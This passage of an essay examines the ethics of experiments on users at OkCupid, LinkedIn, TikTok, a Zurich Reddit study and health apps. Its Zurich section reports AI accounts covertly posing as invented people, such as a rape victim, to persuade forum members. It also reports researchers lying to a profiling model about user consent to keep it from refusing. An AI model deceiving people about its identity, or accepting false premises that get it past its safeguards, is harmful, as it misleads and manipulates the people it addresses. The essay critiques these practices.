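The committee's main finding was that most AI research does not go through full review. Researchers usually work with data that others collected for another purpose, such as medical records or social media posts, and the rule exempts much of this work if the data are public or the researchers record them without identifying anyone. SACHRP's *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (October 2022 version) concludes that much AI research is "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" of the people in the data. One reason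 is that removing names no longer reliably hides people's identities, because someone who combines several datasets may be able to identify them again.

Review might change little even where the rule requires it. The committee expected boards to treat AI research as minimal risk, since companies collect data about nearly everything people do, and to waive consent because getting it would be impracticable. Boards would also mostly overlook harm to groups, such as a model that reinforces an existing bias, because under the rule they should not consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings.

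The July version, published by HHS, the US health department, treated people as human subjects whenever researchers used private information that identified them. In October the committee considered a possible exception for photographs of faces collected from websites, on the grounds that they might not be "about" the people in them. It decided that boards shouldn't have to settle this for each study.

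The October version was also firmer about what counts as research. When an algorithm will be used only on the original data, SACHRP accepted the argument that collecting data only to train or check it isn't research, because the work isn't meant to produce generalizable knowledge. If developers intend to use the algorithm on other people, the committee said, it should get the same oversight as a new medical test. Any adviser that learns from current users to advise future ones would meet this description, so a hospital or university that had signed an assurance would find it hard to call the adviser's experiments product development.

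The committee was thinking mostly of existing data and said little about systems that change people's choices to create new data. But it said that when collecting data is part of the research, as with mobile health devices, people should expect to be asked for voluntary and informed consent. That would protect the users of an exploring adviser at a university. But if a company ran the adviser and later gave a university its logs with the names removed, the university might be able to claim the exemption for existing data, much as Cornell treated Facebook's experiment as already done.

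### The A/B illusion

Meyer's disagreement with Grimmelmann is partly about what an experiment should be compared to. Her *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion* defends an article she wrote with the psychologist Christopher Chabris. They ask readers to imagine a chief executive who thinks employees would save more for retirement if the company told them what colleagues their age were saving. Hardly anybody would object if she sent everyone the new letter on a hunch, or sent everyone the old one. But if she sends each letter to a random half of the staff to find out which works better, people may be outraged. Meyer calls this reaction the *A/B illusion*. She argues that if it would be acceptable to give everyone A and acceptable to give everyone B, it should be acceptable to assign people to A or B at random to learn which works better.

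She applies the argument to Facebook. Before the experiment, some studies suggested that friends' positive posts made users feel worse, and others suggested that negative posts did. Only Facebook could run a large experiment to find out. She thinks Facebook would have exploited its users more by ignoring the evidence and continuing with a feed that might be harming them than by running the experiment.

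Meyer limits the argument to low-risk tests of how a product or policy affects the people who use it. It applies only when telling people in advance would make the results invalid, not when it would merely be inconvenient. She says that if Facebook tried to swing an election through its feed, the right response would be to stop it rather than measure how well it worked, because some practices are wrong whether or not anyone tests them. She also supports independent review beforehand and debriefing afterwards, and says that the Facebook and Cornell researchers should have arranged both voluntarily.

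The law professor Ryan Calo objected that some firms experiment to get more money out of their customers, and that nobody can tell good tests from bad ones unless firms give notice of them. Meyer's conditions exclude such tests in principle, but a company that judges its own compliance can easily conclude that it has met them. Despite their dispute, she and Grimmelmann both want someone outside the project to review it first. They disagree about how suspicious that person should be of experiments in themselves. Grimmelmann and Henry saw Facebook's study as pure research that offered users nothing, while Meyer saw it as an attempt to find out whether a product was safe.

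### Do people dislike experiments or what is in them?

Grimmelmann and Henry cite a survey in which 57% of respondents who had heard of the Facebook study said they wouldn't want someone they cared about to be in it. This doesn't show that people object to experiments, because the respondents may have disliked Facebook hiding their friends' good news, and might have objected just as much if it had hidden it from every user.

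Meyer and six co-authors tried to separate these explanations in 16 studies with 5,873 participants, published in 2019. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow safety rules when they insert tubes into patients' veins. Each participant judged one of three versions, in which the director printed the rules on the doctors' badges, hung up posters, or assigned patients at random to one method or the other and kept whichever saved more lives. Across topics from healthcare to self-driving cars, participants often rated the experiment inappropriate even when both policies were rated appropriate. The effect was just as strong among people with more education and among relevant professionals. Some participants seemed to think that experts should already know what works, or that testing a policy on half of a group requires consent while imposing it on everyone doesn't, but neither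 belief explained the whole effect.

Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn reached a different conclusion in six studies of corporate policies and experiments. When people found every policy in an experiment acceptable, they also accepted the experiment, even if it involved deception, unequal treatment and no consent. When they found one policy unacceptable, they disliked the experiment less than that policy on its own.

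The same three researchers also showed that averages could produce Meyer's result even if nobody disliked experiments. This could happen if people rated each option from 1 to 5, disagreed about which was better, and rated an experiment only as highly as the option they liked least.

| | Badges | Posters | Experiment with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the participants | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| The other half | 2 | 4 | 2 |
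| Average | 3 | 3 | 2 |

In the table, the experiment gets the lowest average even though nobody rates it below the policy they like least. The averages from the 2019 studies couldn't rule out this pattern, because each participant saw only one version. Meyer and three of her co-authors responded in 2020 with five studies in which 1,955 participants judged both policies and the experiment. Many approved of both policies but disapproved of testing them against each other, which the pattern in the table can't explain.

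Some people dislike experiments as such, but this may not be the main reason for the anger at Facebook. In an earlier experiment on 61 million users, the company showed some of them a message encouraging them to vote, and VentureBeat reports that this led about 340,000 more people to vote. That study attracted much less criticism, which is what we would expect if people mainly judge an experiment by what it does to them. If so, a company would do better to ask whether users would accept the least attractive version of an experiment than to defend experiments in general.

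Meyer's argument also doesn't cover everything exploring advisers do, because it assumes that nobody has good reason to prefer A to B. In the opening example, the adviser sends the next person to option B even though it predicts that B will be worse for them than A. Giving B to everyone without learning from it would be bad advice, so the claim that both options are acceptable doesn't justify choosing between them by coin flip. The later benefit could justify the trial. Meyer says she has in mind tests on regular users and employees who stand to gain from the results, and excludes "transient passers-by". Her condition therefore covers the commuter who will use the better road every morning but not the tourist.

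## Tests of altered advice at OkCupid, LinkedIn and TikTok

A month after the outcry over the Facebook paper, the dating site OkCupid announced that it had deliberately given some users false advice. OkCupid shows each pair of users a match percentage. The hosts of WNYC Studios' *An Imperfect Match* explain that the site calculates it from survey questions both people have answered, such as whether they believe in God or like horror movies.

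In a post on OkCupid's blog, *We Experiment On Human Beings!*, cofounder Rudder (2014) wrote that the site's match percentage was very good at predicting which pairs would have long conversations and swap contact details. But he worried that it might work only because people believed it. So OkCupid told some pairs with a 30% match that they were a 90% match, and told some good matches that they were bad ones. The table shows the chance that a pair exchanged four messages, the company's measure of a real conversation.

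| | Told 30% | Told 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Actual match of 30% | 10% | 17% |
| Actual match of 90% | 16% | 20% |

If OkCupid had shown only true scores, it would have learned only the 10% and 20% figures. Good matches talked twice as often as poor ones, but the site had also told them they were good matches, so the difference could have come from the matching, the suggestion or both. Showing some pairs false scores provided the other two figures. Being told they were a 90% match instead of a 30% match added 7 percentage points for poor matches and 4 for good ones. Being a good match added 6 points among pairs told 30% and 3 among pairs told 90%.

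Rudder concluded that the myth of compatibility works just as well as the truth, since 17% and 16% are nearly the same. For a one-point difference to be twice its standard error, OkCupid would have needed about 11,000 pairs in each group. Prisco (2014) reports that OkCupid gave the flattering scores to only a "small sample". Four messages may also be a poor measure of whether two people like each other. One commenter on the post recalled talking for two hours to dates who bored her, hoping their high scores would turn out to be right.

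### Whether OkCupid had to lie

OkCupid needed false scores to learn how strongly a suggestion affects people who don't match, but not to learn whether its matching works. To test the matching, it could have hidden the scores from some pairs and compared the good matches with the poor ones. The site had already run tests that withheld information. It once hid the text of some profiles, and in January 2013 it removed every photo for seven hours. During that time people responded to first messages 44% more often than usual, according to The Week's *OkCupid*.

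Rudder's main defence was that nobody knows how to build a dating site, most ideas are bad, and companies sort them out by experimenting. He added that anyone who uses the internet is the subject of hundreds of experiments at any time. In the interview *It's Not OK Cupid*, Zwillich and Rudder discussed the complaint that a false low score might have kept somebody from meeting "the one". Rudder replied that OkCupid had afterwards given the correct percentage to every user who sent a message under a false one.

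OkCupid did more than Facebook, which never notified anyone. But OkCupid sent its correction only to people who had sent messages. The people with the most to lose were good matches who never wrote to each other because they were told they were bad ones, and the correction didn't reach them.

The first commenter on Rudder's post, who had run psychology experiments, objected that the other tests showed or hid something, but in this one "you're just lying to people". Polonioli and colleagues describe a similar distinction that the researcher Raquel Benbunan-Fich draws between A/B tests of a site's interface and "C/D" experiments, in which a company alters its code to deceive users. Benbunan-Fich recommended asking users for explicit consent to experiments, as websites do for cookies, and setting up an independent board to hear their complaints.

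Giving people false advice is worse than showing them a poorer selection of true information, because it takes away their means of judging. Facebook's users saw fewer cheerful posts, but the posts they saw were genuinely from their friends. A couple who get a false score are still free to choose, but on a false premise. In the theory of incentivized exploration, drivers know that some recommendations are tests and follow them anyway, because most are good. OkCupid could have tried something similar. If it had announced that one in 20 of its 90% scores was really a 30%, users would have read "90%" as 87% on average and probably behaved much as before. The company could still have run most of its experiment, and anyone who disliked the odds could have ignored the scores.

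### LinkedIn's contact suggestions

The professional network LinkedIn randomly gave its members different versions of the algorithm behind "People You May Know", a feature that suggests new contacts. None of the versions gave false advice, and some led to more connections with distant acquaintances. Rajkumar, Saint-Jacques and colleagues (2022) used these experiments in *A causal test of the strength of weak ties* to study how people find jobs. Between 2015 and 2019, the experiments covered over 20 million people, who made about 2 billion new connections and took about 600,000 new jobs.

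The sociologist Mark Granovetter argued in 1973 that acquaintances are often more useful than close friends to someone looking for work, because they move in different circles and hear about different vacancies. This is hard to check by simply comparing people who have many acquaintances with people who have few. Ambitious people may collect acquaintances and also change jobs often, even if the acquaintances don't help. Random assignment removes this problem because it makes ambitious people equally common in the groups that receive each version.

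Suppose members with one version of the algorithm make 10 weak connections on average and members with another make 12, and 3.0% of the first group and 3.1% of the second later join a contact's company. If the versions affect these job moves only through weak connections, the two extra connections raised the chance of such a move by 0.1 percentage points, or 0.05 points each. But a version that produces more weak connections may also change the number of strong ones, so researchers need several experiments to separate the effects.

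Rajkumar and colleagues found that weaker connections led to more job moves, but only up to a point when strength was measured by the number of contacts two people share. On that measure, moderately weak connections helped most. The weakest connections helped most when strength was measured by how often two people interact. Weak connections were more useful in highly digital industries, and strong ones were more useful in the rest.

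Polonioli and colleagues count this study and Facebook's among the most ethically significant A/B tests on social networks. The dispute began when The New York Times reported on the study in September 2022. LinkedIn responded that it had complied with its user agreement and privacy policy, which allows research on members' data. As with Facebook's terms, permission to study that data isn't permission to vary the advice itself. Michael Zimmer, who directs a centre on data ethics at Marquette University, told the newspaper that some users seemed to have had better access to job opportunities than others, and that researchers should consider such long-term consequences.

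The effect on any one member was probably tiny, but the total could be large. If 20 million people were split evenly between two versions and 600,000 of them found jobs, a version that was 1% better would lead to about 3,000 extra job moves in its group. Some of those jobs would otherwise have gone to other applicants, including people who weren't on LinkedIn, so the experiment may have changed who got jobs more than how many people did.

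Still, LinkedIn had to use some algorithm to suggest contacts, and giving every member the same one wouldn't have made it the best. If the usual version suggested too many close contacts, nobody could have known before the experiments that every member was missing the same opportunities.

### TikTok's missing safeguard

TikTok's test put people at risk by leaving their feeds unchanged. In 2021 the company changed its recommendation algorithm to break up long runs of similar videos that could be harmful when watched one after another. That December it announced that it was testing ways to do this. According to a confidential company document that Bloomberg Businessweek reported on in August 2026, TikTok withheld the change from 10% of its US users, about 15 million people.

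TikTok's staff called this kind of holdout test a "backtest". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* that the test ran for up to a year and that TikTok wanted to know whether the safer feed was less "sticky". In *Senators demand answers from TikTok About 'depraved' experiment*, Carville (2026) quotes the document, which describes the decision as "a delicate balance across safety and the ability to measure impact" on daily active users and other core metrics.

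One of the 15 million was a 16-year-old boy in New York State. TikTok's software picked him at random for the holdout group on January 25, 2022, and he died by suicide within a month. TikTok wrote the document in March 2023, after Businessweek asked about teen safety. Its reviewers went through the 7,563 videos he had seen in his last two weeks, about 540 a day. They found that 73% had themes such as sadness or personal struggles but didn't break TikTok's rules, and almost 10% did break them. They called this an "onslaught" and noted that the safeguard "did not take effect on this user by design".

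This doesn't establish that the feed caused his death, or that the safeguard would have prevented it. He might have seen far fewer of these videos with the safeguard, or only slightly fewer, and nobody can know how that would have affected him. The 750 or so videos that broke the rules also suggest a separate failure, because TikTok's moderators were supposed to remove them for everyone.

The experiment can still show how much the safeguard reduced this kind of exposure on average. In a letter of August 19, US senators Blackburn and Blumenthal (2026) asked TikTok for that comparison, the test's start and end dates, the number of minors in each group, and any risk assessment the company had made beforehand.

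TikTok told Businessweek that it was deeply committed to users' safety and kept investing in systems to detect and remove harmful videos. In a later court filing, reported in Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026), it confirmed that in some tests part of its traffic continued to get "the original experience", but denied that this made the platform less safe for those users. The holdout group's feed may have been as safe as it was before the change but still less safe than everyone else's, so whether the denial is right depends on which comparison is used.

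### Placebo buttons and the court cases

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued TikTok in 2024 over harm to young users and added the holdout test to an updated complaint at the end of August 2026. A judge unsealed parts of that complaint on October 7. It also alleges something closer to what OkCupid did. Novak Jones (2026), in *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*, describes Algo Refresh, a tool meant to reset recommendations for people who want to escape unwanted videos. According to the complaint, TikTok gave thousands of users, including children, a version that did nothing, and they believed they had reset their feeds.

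Someone who presses a reset button may feel better about the app, or start choosing videos more carefully, even if the feed doesn't change. Comparing a working button with a placebo separates the effect of the reset from the effect of believing in it, just as OkCupid's false scores separated the effect of matching from the effect of suggestion. Patients in a placebo trial normally know they may get the placebo, but these users didn't know the button might be fake. They had asked for a particular change, some of them to avoid harmful videos.

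TikTok also had an honest alternative, which was to offer the button to a random half of its users and compare the two halves. That wouldn't have isolated the effect of believing the button worked, but it would have shown how launching the tool affected viewing and revenue, which the complaint alleges the company was measuring. A product manager reportedly warned colleagues that the feature was about transparency and control, and that a placebo group "completely conflicts with that". The complaint alleges that TikTok then ran the tests repeatedly in 2023.

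TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations, and the case is pending. In September 2026 it settled a similar case with Alabama. Keller (2026) reports in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* that Alabama gets $116.2 million immediately and another $183.8 million if enough other states settle. Keller considers TikTok's promised product changes weak compared with those Meta accepted in its settlement, and objects that such private deals give the public no real chance to examine or challenge them.

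### Doubt about which version is better

The most deceptive of these tests weren't necessarily the most dangerous.

| | OkCupid's scores | LinkedIn's suggestions | TikTok's holdout | TikTok's placebo (alleged) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False information | Yes | No | No, but users didn't know who lacked the safeguard | Yes |
| Main risk to a user | A wasted or missed introduction | A slightly lower chance of a job | Long runs of distressing videos | The same, after asking to avoid them |
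| Known timing | Ended before July 2014 | 2015 to 2019 | Up to a year | Repeated in 2023 |

Medical researchers also require *equipoise* in randomised trials, meaning real uncertainty about which arm of the trial is better for the people in it. In *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (1987), the philosopher Benjamin Freedman argued that this uncertainty has to exist among experts as a group. A doctor who has a hunch about the better treatment may still enrol patients if well-informed colleagues disagree.

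Not knowing which option will turn out better doesn't always amount to equipoise. In the opening example, option B has an even chance of beating option A, but the possible loss is twice the possible gain. An adviser that recommends B to learn about it can't appeal to equipoise, because it already expects the person to do worse on average, so the person's consent matters more.

LinkedIn has the strongest claim to equipoise. Researchers had disagreed for decades about whether weak or strong connections lead to more jobs, and the answer turned out to depend on the industry and on how strength is measured. But equipoise can end partway through a long series of tests. Once an experiment had clearly shown which suggestions helped people in a given industry, LinkedIn would have needed a new question to justify giving others in that industry the worse suggestions.

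OkCupid was unsure why its scores worked, but Rudder wrote that by every internal measure they predicted relationships very well. The company therefore had good reason to expect people to do better with true scores than with false ones. There was some doubt, because if the scores were worthless, false ones would have misled nobody about their real prospects. That doubt doesn't excuse the lie, since equipoise concerns people's outcomes and doesn't remove the need to tell them the truth. Meyer's defence of A/B tests doesn't justify OkCupid's test either, because nobody would accept a dating site that gave all its users false scores.

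TikTok's case is harder to judge than the senators' letter suggests. Safety features often don't work, and Blackburn and Blumenthal themselves cite earlier disclosures that TikTok executives knew certain safety tools were ineffective. Breaking up runs of sad videos might also hide supportive ones from people who are grieving or recovering. A short test of whether the new safeguard protected people could have met the requirement.

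But TikTok had built the change to reduce harm and gave it to 90% of its users, which suggests that it expected them to be better off. Its recorded reason for the holdout was to measure how the change affected daily use. Uncertainty about the company's own metrics doesn't count as equipoise, because users gain nothing from learning whether people use a safer feed less. Even if the safeguard had only a 50% chance of working, withholding it was the greater risk. The people who got it would lose little if it failed, but the people without it might be exposed to serious harm if it worked.

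If the placebo test happened as alleged, it fails more clearly, because the users had already decided they wanted a different feed and TikTok had a working tool it could have given them.

### When a holdout should end

A *stopping rule* sets out in advance when an experiment will end. In large medical trials, an independent committee reviews the results at set times and can stop the trial if one group is clearly doing better. None of these tests has a publicly known stopping rule.

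The rule should first limit how many people are in the holdout group and for how long. Suppose 60% of TikTok's US users open the app on a given day. With 15 million people held out and 135 million not, the standard error of the difference between the groups is about 0.013 percentage points, so a fall in daily use from 60% to 59.95% would be detectable after one day. A holdout group of 150,000 people would have been enough to detect a fall of half a percentage point. A company needs a group of millions only to measure very small effects or effects on small subgroups, and it needs months only to measure effects that build up slowly.

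A new contact on LinkedIn may lead to a job years later, so by the time anyone could see that one version of the suggestions was worse, most of its users would already have missed out. But a company can stop treating users unequally long before it stops measuring the effects. LinkedIn could vary its suggestions for a month, give everyone the same version again, and follow the two groups' careers for years. It could also show more of the useful suggestions to the group that had missed them.

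Checking a test's results repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely. If a team checks five times and stops as soon as the difference passes the usual 5% threshold, it will stop because of chance about 14% of the time. Medical trials therefore demand much stronger evidence at the early checks. But when a company is testing a safety feature by withholding it from some users, a false alarm does little damage. The company gives everyone the feature sooner than it had to and learns less about its effects. It should therefore stop on weaker evidence of harm than a drug trial would need to declare a success.

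Companies also have to include harm among the measures that would make them stop a test. They already monitor business and technical measures during A/B tests to catch serious problems. Polonioli and colleagues propose adding "ethical guardrails", which would differ between industries. For TikTok, a suitable measure would have been the share of people's viewing made up of long runs of distressing videos.

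An average can look fine while a few people are being harmed, so some limits should apply to each person. Drug trials often allow "rescue" treatment for a patient who gets worse. TikTok could have left minors out of the holdout group and switched the safeguard on for anyone in it whose feed passed a set level of distressing videos. The company probably had much of the software for this, because the safeguard had to recognise clusters of similar videos to break them up. This would have slightly reduced the measured difference between the groups, because some of the holdout group would have received the safeguard.

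A company has little reason to prolong a holdout if no result would change what it does. If TikTok was going to keep the safeguard whatever happened to daily use, the engagement figures were useful mainly for forecasting revenue or adjusting the design. If a large enough fall in use would have led it to weaken or drop the safeguard, 15 million people went without protection to help the company decide how much engagement it would give up for safety. Blackburn and Blumenthal asked TikTok whether it had ever abandoned or changed a safety feature because of its effect on engagement.

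## The University of Zurich's undisclosed AI comments on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich experimented on Reddit users by posting AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a forum with nearly four million members where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. The researchers had consulted an ethics committee beforehand but did not follow its main recommendations. Members found out about the experiment on April 26, 2025, when the forum's moderators told them.

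### How the accounts worked

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' anonymous draft, describes how software randomly assigned each new post to one of three methods of writing a reply. Language models wrote 16 candidate replies, another model chose one in a knockout tournament, and it was posted from one of the researchers' accounts after a delay of at least ten minutes. For one of the methods, a further model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments to guess their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.

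When a reply changes a poster's mind, even partly, the poster can award it a "delta". The researchers counted how many of their comments earned one.

| Type of comment | What the model had to work with | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | The post and the poster's inferred traits | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | The post only | 17% | 12% to 23% |
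| Community-aligned | The post, plus training on past comments that earned deltas | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human | Not applicable | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The draft concludes that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people. But the researchers randomized posts only among the three AI methods, so the comparison with human replies was not randomized. They also excluded 583 of the 1,061 posts because the posts were later deleted. Even if none of those posts would have produced a delta, the AI rate across all 1,061 would be about 7%, more than twice the human rate. The AI comments probably earned deltas more often than human comments, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

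A delta shows that the poster acknowledged a good point, not that the change of mind lasted. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded* also criticises the study for not controlling for bots and trolls among the forum's own users.

Comments personalised using profiles of the posters did 1.2 percentage points better than generic ones, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. If the posts were evenly split, the standard error of that difference is about four points, and the researchers would have needed around 16,000 posts per method for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small.

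### Invented people

The CMV Mod Team's announcement, *META* (2025), lists some of the identities the accounts adopted, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital.

Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments, which the moderators released with Reddit's permission. In 43% of them, the account claimed an identity, such as a profession, an ethnicity or a past trauma, and about 65% appealed to personal experience.

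The false identities make the results hard to interpret. A reader may find an argument about sexual assault more convincing from someone who claims to have survived one, so the 18% may partly reflect how persuasive false testimony is. A chatbot that was honest about being a chatbot couldn't make such a claim. The archive doesn't show which method produced which comment, so outsiders can't use it to check how much the false identities contributed.

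### What the ethics committee reviewed

The ethics committee of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences reviewed the plan in April 2024, according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025). The study was one of four in a project on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political discussions. The committee knew where the chatbots would operate. A news report in the AI Incident Database quotes the university as saying that the project involved chatbots "in online forums and subreddits" (Reddit's individual forums).

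The committee warned that the study would be "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers told participants nothing while the experiment was running and broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments.

The university says the committee's recommendations aren't legally binding and that researchers are responsible for their own projects. The researchers described the study as approved and gave the moderators an approval number. Ho (2025) reported in The Washington Post that, according to the researchers, the committee had accepted that getting consent beforehand was "impractical". Both accounts could be true, since a committee that can only advise may let a study go ahead while recommending changes. Zurich's committee reviewed the Reddit study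 but couldn't enforce its advice, whereas Cornell's board had decided that it didn't need to review Facebook's experiment.

The moderators say that the committee had authorised arguments based on people's values, and that the researchers later switched to personalised and fine-tuned arguments without consulting it again. The researchers had also cited a provision that lets researchers apply for approval of a group of studies before settling the details of each. The committee therefore apparently never considered the profiling.

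The researchers' main safeguard was to read every comment and remove harmful ones. But the study's plan, quoted in political scientist Munger's *do not worry about ethical implications*, allowed them to do this "before or shortly after" a comment appeared, so some users may have seen comments that no researcher had checked. The researchers also left hundreds of false identities in place.

The researchers falsely told the profiling model in its instructions that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. They presumably wanted to keep the model from refusing the task.

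A committee can't read in advance everything a language model will write, but it can ban claims of personal experience and require a new review if the method changes. The Zurich researchers could easily have enforced such a ban because they were already reading the comments.

### The dispute and its outcome

The researchers told the moderators that revealing the AI "would have rendered the study unfeasible". They apologised for breaking the forum's rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it and that members had asked for opposing arguments. In their draft, they add that earlier studies mostly used paid participants who knew researchers were watching them, so those results might not apply to ordinary life.

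The moderators replied that members hadn't come to the forum to debate with AI or be experimented on. The moderators would have refused permission, though they had helped other researchers who asked first. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level".

In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the information scientist Casey Fiesler calls the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she has seen. Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, points to a harm that individual consent forms don't cover. If members can no longer trust that they are talking to people, the forum may stop working even for those who never received an AI comment.

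In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, the bioethicist Samia Hurst sets out when researchers may skip prior consent. As under the US rules, the study must involve no more than minimal risk, and the researchers must debrief participants afterwards. She also requires that no other method could answer the question, that the knowledge be worth the intrusion, and that participants can withdraw their data. Hurst would have required the moderators' permission too, just as researchers need a school's permission to study its pupils. She thinks posing as a trauma therapist probably meant the study was no longer low-risk, but admits she might not have foreseen it.

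The researchers contacted the moderators on March 17, after the experiment. The moderators complained to the university and waited for its response before telling members 40 days later. The university initially defended publication, arguing that the project produced important insights and the risks were minimal.

After the public outcry, the researchers apologised and decided not to publish. They also permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. Reddit banned the accounts and said it was preparing formal legal demands. The university issued a formal warning to the principal investigator and has kept the researchers' names private.

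The committee promised stricter reviews and said it would coordinate with online communities before future experiments. It didn't say its advice would become binding. The university also announced an investigation into how the study was run and reviewed, but no findings are publicly known.

Other researchers are still using the comments to learn from the experiment, even though the paper was withdrawn. Jaidka and Ahmed treated their 2026 analysis of the comments as exempt from ethics review because the archive consists of public posts written by software.

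### Would disclosure have spoiled the measurement?

The Zurich researchers were right that disclosure can change the result, but its effect depends on what people are told. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants debated questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants were told that they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more easily persuaded.

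*Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which such labels made no difference. Telling people that a chatbot is trying to persuade them seems to matter more. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), this reduced persuasion by 6.8 points compared with revealing only that the chatbot was an AI.

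These results show that labelling every Reddit comment might have changed the delta rates, perhaps upwards, but not that the researchers had to experiment on people who hadn't agreed to take part. People can agree to join a study without knowing which messages an AI wrote or what the researchers are testing. For example, in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 participants chose a book using a search engine or a chatbot, without being told that a fifth of the products were being promoted.

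Researchers can also measure what people do rather than rely on their stated opinions. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured real donations to Save the Children and found AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers.

The Zurich researchers could have recruited forum users who consented to the study after being told that some replies to their posts over the next six months might come from AI. They could then have randomly assigned each post an AI or a human reply. The warning might have made users more suspicious, but of both kinds of reply, so the comparison could still have been useful. It would also have been fairer than the comparison in the draft, which had no randomly assigned human replies.

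Volunteers might differ from other members, and this forum's moderators would still have had to allow undisclosed AI comments. If the moderators refused, the researchers could have set up a separate forum or used old discussions. According to RNZ's *Research, ethics, and artificial intelligence* (2025), OpenAI used old discussions and had people rate replies to them without knowing who wrote each reply. That method protects forum users, but researchers can't use it to learn whether the original poster would have changed their mind.

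### Eight weeks of covert argument

A later experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), tested covert persuasion in everyday chatbot use. It randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

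| | Change in attitudes, in standard deviations | Equivalent change on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect is small enough that it could be due to chance. With about 1,050 people in each group, the standard error would be around 0.04 standard deviations, or somewhat less if the analysis adjusted for people's earlier views. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of secrecy, because people in the open conversation were certain to hear the arguments, while someone who never mentioned the policy to the covert chatbot might have heard none.

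But the researchers were partly trying to capture that difference in exposure. A chatbot can't make its users sit through a political debate, so Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. That conclusion supports the Zurich researchers' complaint that artificial settings can mislead, but it undermines their claim that only a secret experiment could do better.

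The two studies' results aren't directly comparable. Members of r/changemyview ask people to challenge their opinions, which makes them more like the participants in the open conversation, even though they didn't know that an AI was replying. The Zurich results are therefore weak evidence of how well a covert campaign would work on people who hadn't asked for an argument.

Velez and colleagues' participants presumably knew that they were in a study and using an AI, but not that it would argue against their views. The abstract doesn't include the terms of their consent or when the researchers debriefed them. Those details matter because someone who agrees to try a chatbot hasn't necessarily agreed to eight weeks of hidden political persuasion. In an honest consent form, the researchers could have said that the chatbot might behave differently for different people and that they would explain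 why only at the end.

The experiment nevertheless shows that researchers can study covert persuasion over weeks of ordinary use with enrolled participants. The Zurich team's case for secrecy is stronger for the narrower question of how people on an existing public forum respond to an AI they believe is human. Even then, the team could have asked the moderators for permission without telling individual members, and secrecy didn't require its accounts to pose as rape victims.

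## Health coaching apps that experiment with consent

Unlike the Zurich team, the researchers behind two health apps recruited volunteers for their experiments. They let a learning algorithm decide, partly by chance, when to send each person advice.

HeartSteps encourages people to walk, and Oralytics encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. In both, the algorithm decides only whether to send a message to the person's phone, and the person can ignore it. The table is based on *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019), *Did we personalize?* (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023), *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), and *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions*.

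| | HeartSteps | Oralytics |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 91 people with mildly high blood pressure | 79 patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles |
| Decision times | Five a day for about 90 days | Two a day for 70 days |
| Messages | Suggestions for physical activity that suit the person's situation | Feedback on brushing, dental advice, or a chance to win a gift for oneself or a charity |
| Reward | Logarithm of steps in the next 30 minutes | Brushing quality in seconds, adjusted for the effect of prompts on later brushing |
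| Data the algorithm learns from | That person's own | Everyone's |
| Updates | Every night | Every Sunday |

HeartSteps calculates its reward from the logarithm of the step count, so going from 100 steps to 200 raises the reward as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. A Fitbit counts the steps, and sensors in an electric toothbrush record brushing.

### Randomizing one person many times

A *micro-randomized trial* makes a new random choice for each person every time the app could send a message, whereas a conventional trial assigns each person to a treatment once. In the first HeartSteps trial, 37 inactive but healthy adults had five of these decision times a day for 42 days (up to 7,770 random choices in total). The probability of a suggestion stayed fixed, as the app did not yet use a learning algorithm. The researchers could then compare what people did in the half hour after a suggestion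 with what they did in the half hour after a decision time without one, and see whether the difference depended on the weather, the place or the time of day.

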